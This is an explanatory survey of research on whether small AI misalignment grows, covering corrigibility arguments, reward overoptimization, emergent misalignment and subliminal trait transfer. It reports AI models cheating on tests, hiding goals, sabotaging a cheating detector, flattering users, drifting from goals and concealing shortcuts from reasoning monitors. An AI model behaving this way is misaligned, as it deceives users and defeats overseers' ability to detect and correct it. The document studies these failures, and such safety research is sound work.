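The best-known argument for a factor below 1 is in Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). He accepted that an AI normally prefers successors that share its own preferences, so a distorted copy of human preferences would persist. It would drift further if later AIs also failed to pass on their values. But he argued that a corrigible AI wants successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would want the next AI to know them better.

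Christiano called this a broad basin of attraction, a region of starting points that all lead towards the same place. He compared successive AIs to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to the side leads back to the path rather than to a fall, as it would on a balance beam. If he is right, developers need only get the first AI close enough to be corrigible, and its remaining errors will shrink.

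Christiano's argument depends on why the AI accepts correction. He wrote that if it does so only because it shares its overseer's long-term values and thinks correction will help achieve them, a slight divergence in values would make the two adversaries and "totally break corrigibility". He wanted AIs that instead act on the overseer's current preferences, including the preference to stay in control. He thought they could learn this without a precise model of human values, since it is fairly easy to predict that people do not want an AI to lie to them, and a smarter AI should predict this more reliably.

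The forum essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) describes how such a chain might work. Developers first train an AI they can trust with research projects that would take a person a year. They then ask it to build an AI they can trust with two-year projects, and so on. Ten doublings would lead to projects of about a thousand years, and no AI in the chain would have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

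Each AI would still need a way to check work that it could not do alone. Several one-year AIs could divide the work of grading a two-year AI. A grader could also test an AI on hard forecasting questions about past events, looking up the answers and keeping them from the AI. More capable AIs would produce work that was harder to check, but they could also put more effort into checking.

Some evidence suggests that AIs could help with this. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% over 800 combined hours of work. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to the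 large models that Anthropic sells.

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct but much weaker evidence. The researchers had a small model improve its own answers over up to 20 rounds and tracked an index of changes in meaning, wording and structure. The index rose at first and levelled off after three to five rounds, as it would with *a* below 1. But they stopped any run in which the index passed a set threshold, which prevented much of the growth they were looking for. An answer can also change a great deal without any change in the model's values. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled down, 27.5% and 91.5%.

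### Errors that nobody notices

Jeremy Gillen doubts that corrigible AIs would keep improving in this way. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he argues that developers would quickly fix the faults they could see and then run out of useful feedback. He compares them to engineers who must build a cargo ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years at sea, but can test it only on a lake. They can find every leak that shows up on the lake, but to prepare for the storm they need a theory of how it differs from the lake. Gillen thinks AI developers lack such a theory.

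In this comparison, the storm is the situation after an AI has run perhaps ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen expects this reflection to reveal goals that were not obvious before, and gives examples from human psychology. A person may have a desire they never think about until they have the means to pursue it. Someone else may behave well by imagining a mentor's approval, but only where they think the mentor knows more than they do, so the imagined mentor influences them less as they learn more.

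A corrigible AI would want to report such faults, but Gillen thinks it would have to guess how it might change, as its developers do. Training against a visible fault may also teach the AI only to pass the tests. Gillen agrees that each fix improves the odds a little, but thinks this approach will almost certainly fail. He reached that conclusion by listing faults that tests would miss, and admits that this method could lead him to overestimate the danger.

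The AIs that judge their successors could make the problem worse. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that developers might update a judge using outputs it had previously approved, which could reinforce its blind spots. A misaligned AI could also deliberately align its successor with itself. It would not have to be strong enough to take over, because it could leave that to a later generation.

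Commenters on the forum essay raised other objections. One asked what would happen if alignment had a 98% chance of surviving each step. It would have about an 82% chance of surviving ten steps, but only a 13% chance of surviving 100. The same commenter argued that alignment is not a single skill that one AI can pass to the next, because each level of ability brings new problems. For instance, teaching a model not to make up facts might do little to stop it from flattering people. The commenter compared this to computer security, where programmers keep fixing old holes while new features create more. In the model, *w* would then never fall to zero and might rise.

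Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found a case in which repeated training made safe models steadily less safe. They started with models that refused or safely answered each of 20 harmful requests. They added a harmless remark, such as "Excellent", to each request, then trained the model to answer the original request as it would have answered the one with the remark. They used the updated model as the teacher for the next round.

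The remark did not make the original models more likely to comply with harmful requests. But after many rounds, one model's compliance on a separate set of 440 such requests rose from 31% to 97%, and another's from 26% to 94%. Compliance also rose when a simulated user praised the model's refusals. In tests on models of six sizes, the increase was greater in larger models.

The researchers suspect that the remark slightly changed the first few words of each answer and that repeated training amplified the change, which required no hidden goal in the model. But the same remark pushed the model in every round, so a steady rise could also occur with *a* = 1 and a fairly large *w*. The direction of the push also mattered, since compliance stayed about the same or fell when the added remark was "Do not help with my request". Nobody checked and corrected the model between rounds, as developers presumably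 would with a real successor. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small changes can build up unnoticed, but weak evidence about chains in which each AI tries to align the next.

### What a single factor leaves out

Christiano and Gillen could both be right about different errors. Suppose each generation adds new error of *w* = 0.01, of which 90% is visible and shrinks by 5% per generation, while the other 10% is hidden and grows by 5%. After ten generations, the visible error is 0.07 and the hidden error is 0.01. The visible error then levels off below 0.18, which would look like success, but the hidden error overtakes it in the 46th generation and reaches 2.6 by the 100th. In the long run, the fastest-growing part makes up most of the total error, even if it starts very small.

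The factor *a* might depend on how large the error already is. Christiano's basin must have an edge, since a sufficiently misaligned AI would not want correction. Suppose *a* is 0.95 while the error is below 0.3 and 1.05 above that. If each handover adds 0.01, the error settles near 0.2 and stays inside the basin. A single handover that added 0.15 would then push the error over the edge, and it would keep growing. If each handover added 0.02, the error would cross the edge in the 28th generation without any unusual mistake. Christiano accepted that some small changes would take an AI out of the basin, and hoped that developers could make those changes unlikely.

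The model also assumes that every new error points in the same direction. If the directions were random and *a* were 1, many errors would cancel out, and the typical total after 100 generations would be about 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 instead of 1. Errors from chance differences between training runs might cancel out this way, but errors from a flaw in how every generation judges the next would probably point the same way each time.

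Finally, *x* measures how far an AI's values are from people's, not the regret. An error that levels off at 0.2 could still become more harmful as later generations optimise harder. A factor below 1 would guarantee a good result only if people could tolerate the remaining error even when a superintelligence acted on it.

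## What experiments on AI models have found

Researchers can't test a slightly misaligned superintelligence, but they can give weaker models slightly wrong goals and measure what happens. Their experiments now bear on all four ways a small error might grow: stronger optimisation, unfamiliar situations, more time and successor systems.

### Pushing a reward model harder

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of Goodhart's law in language models. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers replaced people with a large reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. The gold model chose the better of two answers about 100,000 times, and the researchers used most of these choices to train smaller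 reward models as proxies. They then used the proxies to improve the answers of a GPT-3 language model.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the model from its original behaviour by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. If the original model's gold score is 0, the average gold score afterwards was close to

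*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Both formulas describe a curve that rises to a peak and then falls. The curve returns to its starting level at twice the distance of the peak with best-of-*n*, and at about 2.7 times the distance with reinforcement learning. Beyond that point, people would have been better off with the original model, although the proxy's score is still rising.

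The table uses invented values for best-of-*n*, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers the proxy chooses from | Distance *d* | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

Quality falls slowly here because best-of-*n* is a weak form of search, and increasing *d* further takes many more answers. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

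One of their questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, "A sponge" got the highest proxy score. Out of 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge and a much lower gold score. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. The decline in gold score is therefore an average over many questions, and the gold model's scores are imperfect too.

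Gao and colleagues attribute this decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, because independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused it. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then reward answers that are far too long.

Two of their results are more encouraging. Larger proxies and more data led to better answers and less over-optimisation. And a language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy any more than one with 1.2 billion, although they compared only these two sizes.

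Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of collecting new judgments and retraining the proxy during training. If α and β stayed the same, dividing the training into *k* stages with a fresh proxy for each would add β*d* log *k* to the final score. The peak would be *k* times as far away and *k* times as high. Spacecraft navigators get the same benefit from correcting course in flight. Gao and colleagues expected the benefit of retraining to stop growing beyond some number of stages.

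True quality rises and then falls even without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. They measured true quality by GPT-4's judgments.

### How much feedback a stronger optimiser needs

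If more data moves the peak, developers might hope to collect enough of it to keep up with stronger optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that this becomes expensive very quickly. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that developers allow, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly as

√min(*K*, log *M*).

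This is like picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of a million draws is not much better than the best of a thousand. *M* comparisons provide information about at most 2*M* answers, so once *K* is larger than about log *M*, the data no longer contains enough information to guide further optimisation. By this formula, it would take a trillion comparisons to double the greatest improvement that 1,000 allow.

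Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and measured the best result each proxy could achieve on new questions. The results followed the predicted curve closely, even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

Their mathematics also shows that a proxy based on limited data need not make results worse when it is optimized harder. Suppose the proxy gives each answer the value one should expect from the data, so an answer that nobody has any information about gets an average score. Optimizing this proxy harder eventually stops helping, but it never makes the expected result worse. Gao's proxies presumably did not meet this standard because they gave high scores to unusual answers without good evidence. An AI that was properly unsure about people's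 values might similarly do less good than it could without doing harm, but the proof assumes that the data is a fair guide to those values and that the AI could not have influenced the data.

### When more capable agents do worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine wrong reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting covid restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each reward and measured how well each network served the intended goal.

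In one traffic task, the intended goal was to shorten the average commute, but the networks were rewarded for a high average speed. Small networks controlling a car on a slip road merged it into the motorway traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway kept moving fast, but the people in the stopped car never reached work.

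The true score fell as networks got larger in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size, when the network switched to a different strategy.

| What was wrong with the reward | Cases | Larger networks did worse | Sudden fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right aims, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different aims standing in for the right ones | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measured only part of the road network | 1 | 1 | 1 |

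Wrong weights were usually less harmful than wrong aims, as in the earlier example of the AIs that divided resources between happiness and variety. But nine invented cases are too few to establish a rule, and one of the wrong weights that seemed harmless in the Atari game became harmful when Pan and colleagues trained the agent for longer.

A strong correlation between the reward and the true goal did not prevent the problem. In most of the cases examined, the two remained positively correlated even after training. Some of the harm was fairly mild, and a person might well prefer the results in the covid and insulin tasks. In the covid task, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. They did worse only because the true goal included the political damage from acting before people could see the danger. In the insulin task, the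 larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but spent too much money.

The sudden falls are more worrying for anyone who hopes to learn from weaker systems. A developer who tested only the smaller traffic networks would have seen sensible driving and had little warning of how the larger ones would behave. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad strategies by comparing each network's actions with those of a trusted network. Every detector they tried did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of the five test sets.

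### How often current models cheat

By 2026, the most capable models did not always exploit bad rewards the most. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8%.

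Two of the strongest public models are among those that cheat least, so greater ability evidently doesn't make cheating inevitable. The large differences between companies suggest that cheating depends heavily on how developers train their models. But Gray Swan thinks the rate should be very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If every opportunity were as tempting as those in the test, and each choice were independent, a model with a cheating rate of 0.8% would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance would be more than 98%.

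The test can count only the cheating that its scoring detects, and the people or AI models that researchers usually rely on to spot cheating can miss it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by putting deliberate loopholes in tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer, so that a program can tell whether the agent used one. Some of the agent's instructions warn about the loophole and others don't, which tests whether a general warning can prevent tricks that its writer did not foresee.

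### Narrow faults that spread

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in *Nature*, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a fault trained into a model on one kind of programming task can spread to situations unrelated to programming. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it ordinary questions, such as what it wished for or what it thought about people and AIs. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o almost never did this.

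In a second version of the experiment, the code had the same security holes, but the user asked for them in order to teach a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone did not cause the broad misalignment in the first version. Training on examples of betraying the user seems to have made the first model more like a malicious assistant in general.

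This result is the clearest experimental evidence against Grace's expectation that an AI's errors will be small because it learns from data. The model generalised from one kind of bad behaviour in the data to many others. But GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most of the selected questions, and the researchers had trained it on thousands of examples of bad behaviour with nothing to balance them.

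Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why misalignment spreads more to some questions than to others after narrow harmful training. They could partly predict how misaligned a model's answer would be after the training from its internal activity as it read the question before the training. The training also changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training examples and the unrelated questions. They tried different learning schedules, but none produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

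### A change of wording that stopped the spread

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) studied whether a fault could spread in this way during more realistic training. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with a signal that means success. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real programming tasks that were vulnerable to these tricks, but did not train it to do anything else harmful.

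The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time its scores on every test of misalignment got worse. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to hide them and appear aligned. When they asked it to work on code for a tool that would detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

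A small change to the training instructions, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated on more than 99% of them. The researchers call this inoculation prompting. A likely explanation is that the model had learned to associate cheating with being untrustworthy, and the new instructions removed that association.

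Here the same fault either spread widely or stayed mostly within one kind of task, depending on what the model learned the fault meant. So we can't tell how dangerous an error is from its size in training alone. The result also gives developers an easy way to contain a fault they can't remove, but they have to write an instruction permitting that kind of cheating, and they can't do this for faults they haven't thought of.

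### Drift during long tasks

These faults came from training, but an agent can also drift from its goal during a single long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested this in a simulated stock-trading job. They gave each agent a goal and then exposed it to competing goals. In some runs, the agent first had to pursue a different goal for a while as a step towards its own. They measured drift as the difference between the agent's choices and those of an agent that faced no such pressure.

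Every agent drifted from its goal to some extent, and the drift was stronger over long periods and under deliberate pressure to abandon the goal. Drift varied greatly between models. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra software to help it keep track of its task, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) in the hardest setting. It drifted slightly more in other settings.

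Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents drift partly because they increasingly copy patterns from earlier in the task. An agent that has bought a certain kind of share many times may keep buying it after the reason for buying it has gone. This resembles the driving program whose early errors lead to later ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the same test, also concludes that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals.

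This kind of drift is evidence that errors can grow with time, but it is easy to correct. The agent's parameters do not change during the task, so its developers can restart it with a clean record and the original goal. Such a reset might not be possible for a superintelligence that ran for years, particularly if it kept learning or wrote its own notes. But a superintelligence might also be much better at remembering its original goal.

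### Traits that pass to another model

An AI that helps train its successor might also pass on a fault that neither it nor its developers know about. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues showed one way this could happen. They told a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers from its output, then trained a second model, the student, on the lists. When the teacher had been told to love owls, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

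The student can pick up more than a single word. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a student that replies "Purrfect!" and writes enthusiastically about cats after learning from a cat-loving teacher. Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that had become misaligned through harmful training. Some of its students gave misaligned answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data.

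People inspecting the lists would have found nothing wrong, so this kind of inheritance would be hard to catch by checking the training data. But the inheritance happened reliably only when the teacher and student had started as the same model or very similar ones. Developers could probably avoid much of the danger by building each generation from a new starting point or by using a different model to produce its training data.

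The effect may also depend on how developers train the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. The paper concentrates on models whose parameters are public, because OpenAI does not reveal how its training service works. It therefore can't settle whether LoRA also explains the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably.

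This experiment is evidence that an error can pass from one AI to the next, as in the earlier model of successive AIs, but not that the error grows. The student acquired some of its teacher's trait, but the trait was not stronger than the teacher's. To show growth, researchers would have to train a long chain of students and find that the trait got stronger along the way.

### Wrong aims or plain confusion

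Much of the case for catastrophe assumes that a misaligned AI will pursue its wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether current models fail in this way. They ran models on the same tasks repeatedly and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. A model's incoherence is

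variance / (bias² + variance).

Incoherence is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a model whose mistakes differ each time and cancel out on average.

On every task and leading model that Hägele and colleagues measured, failures became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. We would expect the opposite if a small, constant bias simply added up. For example, if each step added a systematic error of 0.1 and an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the accumulated systematic error would equal the standard deviation of the accumulated random error after 100 steps and exceed it after that, so longer runs would fail more consistently.

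| Steps | Total systematic error | Typical total random error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1% |

The random errors partly cancel out, so after enough steps the systematic error accounts for nearly all of the total. The models in *The Hot Mess of AI* showed the opposite pattern. This may be because an early random error sent the rest of the attempt in a different direction, so later errors did not cancel it out. Models may also spend longer on tasks that confuse them, in which case the length of a task would not itself be the cause.

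An AI that fails incoherently is less likely to take over the world, since a takeover would probably require many steps towards the same end. It could still cause serious accidents that would be hard to predict. But the result is weak evidence about a superintelligence. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others, so Hägele and colleagues concluded only that scale alone seems unlikely to remove incoherence. Also, an AI too incoherent to complete a long project would plan too poorly to count as a superintelligence.

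### AI researchers that repair other models

If AIs can repair faults in other AIs, errors might shrink from one generation to the next. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a test of such repairs in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to find training methods and data that would reduce each of ten faults in small open models without making the models less capable. The faults included deception and flattery, and existing tests can measure all ten.

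The agents succeeded with all ten. Anthropic reports that their best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen, in long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents could test one idea after another against the score, so this comparison is better evidence of how well they can improve a measurement than of the quality of their first ideas.

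Agents that try to raise a score may also cheat. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact in which agents did alignment research by themselves. The agents sometimes cheated openly, and the researchers could not easily predict when. The agents also often misunderstood a task's purpose, because the score did not quite capture it. Each project produced a couple of hundred sets of changes full of jargon, and people who read through them often got the wrong idea of what had happened.

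*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research could produce a convincing but wrong case that a dangerous AI is safe, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the research. The danger would be greatest where nobody can reliably check the answer.

### Judging research without a score

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well AI models judge research proposals. Ten safety researchers rated 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs in which a researcher strongly preferred one proposal, and asked AI models to guess which. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The other models were statistically no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that experienced researchers would be right 77% of the time.

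Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could think for longer, which suggests that the ability was starting to appear. No other model improved consistently with more thinking. Merely reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they were told not to.

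The human standard was not very firm either, since the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only judgments they felt sure about. Baig and colleagues then raised agreement further by keeping only pairs with a large difference in score. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had written very little reasoning, so neither had given a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the research, so the test can't show whether the people or the models were better at picking projects that would have worked.

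AI models do much better when they can run experiments to check whether they are right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI development. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 could match the best human expert's score with less than half the computing power, though the margin of error on that advantage was wide (1.15 to 4.37 times). Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human attempt.

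These tests suggest that AIs can already help remove faults that people know how to measure, but they don't yet show that AIs can choose what to measure. This is close to what Gillen fears, that visible errors will shrink while hidden ones remain. On Sherburn's measure, the models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but nobody knows whether their ability to judge research that has no score will improve as fast.

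### Faults that people planted and could remove

Researchers deliberately introduced or tried to provoke most of the faults in these experiments. Pan and colleagues wrote the wrong rewards, Betley and colleagues chose the insecure code, and Anthropic's researchers gave their model a guide to cheating. Such experiments can show that a small error can spread, but not how often it would spread in a model whose developers were trying to prevent it. Gao and colleagues' experiment is an exception because the errors in their proxies came from learning with limited data, which is also how a superintelligence might acquire slightly wrong values.

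A planted fault is also easier to find. Researchers who have trained a model to love owls know to ask the models trained on its output about owls. If a superintelligence's idea of a good life were slightly wrong, nobody would know which question to ask. Good results on the available tests would not solve this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in the company's own tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

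None of the models could stop the researchers from changing or deleting it. Anthropic's model came closest to resisting when it sabotaged the tool for detecting cheating, but the researchers noticed and could retrain the model. The experiments therefore test whether errors grow, but barely test the other half of von Wendt's argument, that nobody could correct them. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for a model that could.

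## What deployed and production systems have shown

Developers and researchers have also found faults that nobody planted. Four well-documented examples come from a popular chatbot, a social media feed, a small training run at Google and a government security test. In each case, the system's goal was close to the intended one.

### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with people far too readily. It flattered them, fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it endorsing harmful statements. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem.

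The changes that caused this looked minor. OpenAI trains its models to give responses that score well on several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

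Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes favours the flattering answer by 0.12 points. The frank answer still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer scores 0.06 points higher, and training pushes the model towards it. Developers who tested the changes one at a time would see the model choose the frank answer in each test.

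Before launch, the combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of abilities and behaviour. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured flattery, although its written guidelines for models discourage it. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. The company then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had helped cause the flattery, so this one was poorly suited to finding it.

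Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company chose to rely on the good test results instead and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter had also noticed signs of trouble that nobody acted on in time.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see the problem clearly from user feedback and its own monitoring. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

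OpenAI fixed the problem quickly because it still had the old version and the new one did nothing to stop the switch. But restoring the old model could not undo what people had already done on the new one's advice. OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery before each launch and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is still a proxy but probably a better one than an immediate rating.

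### Feeds that rank posts by engagement

Social media companies have relied on a nearly right goal for much longer. Many of their feeds rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to respond to a post or spend time on it. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Engagement is a reasonable proxy because people often engage with things that interest them. Ziv Epstein, who led a recent study of feeds, told Stanford University (2026) that platforms use it because it is easy to measure, and that they in effect equate it with people's values.

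In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between engagement and user satisfaction on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about all the posts in random order. Because people chose which accounts to follow, the newest posts were a baseline that already reflected some of their preferences.

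The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| What users rated | Algorithm's posts compared with the newest posts |
|---|---|
| Anger in political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger in all posts | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
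| How they felt about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Whether they wanted to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Whether they wanted to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Overall, users liked the algorithm's posts very slightly more than the newest ones, so the proxy did not fail completely. But the political posts it chose were much angrier than those in the newest-first feed, and users wanted them less. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it succeeded by the company's measure even though users reported hardly any benefit.

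Milli and colleagues then ranked the same posts by whether users said they wanted to see them. The posts in the resulting feed were happier, less angry and less hostile. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing posts by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. So the better proxy was also flawed, and might show people fewer views they disagreed with. The researchers got a better result by choosing the less hostile post whenever a user had rated two posts equally.

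It is less clear whether the harm grows over time. Writers may learn to produce whatever the algorithm promotes, and users may follow the angry accounts it shows them, which would make even the newest posts angrier. The audit could not detect this because it compared the feeds at one point in time. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other side over periods of up to three months, but they could not test whether ranking changes what people write.

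Fixing a feed is technically easy. Twitter's users could already switch to a feed of the newest posts. In a two-month experiment covering about 20 million posts, researchers at Northwestern University (2026) compared an engagement-based feed with one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The redesigned feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they still enjoyed the platform.

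A company that earns money from people's attention may have little reason to make such a feed the default. If the company wants engagement, its algorithm does what its designers intend, so it counts as aligned by Dung's definition, though perhaps not by Ngo and Bales's. Such a mismatch can last for years after researchers have measured it, because the people who could correct it may not want to.

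### A penalty that hid its own effect

A training mistake at Google made a model's shortcuts harder to detect. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts. By accident, the penalty also covered what the model wrote in its reasoning, so the model could avoid some of the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

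*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have missed this and thought the penalty was working.

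If those signs rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts, there would have been 1,260 shortcuts at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The number the model did not mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, roughly a fourfold increase.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning them. Google found the effect by comparing the reasoning with the solutions, a second source of information like the velocity figures that might have saved Mars Climate Orbiter.

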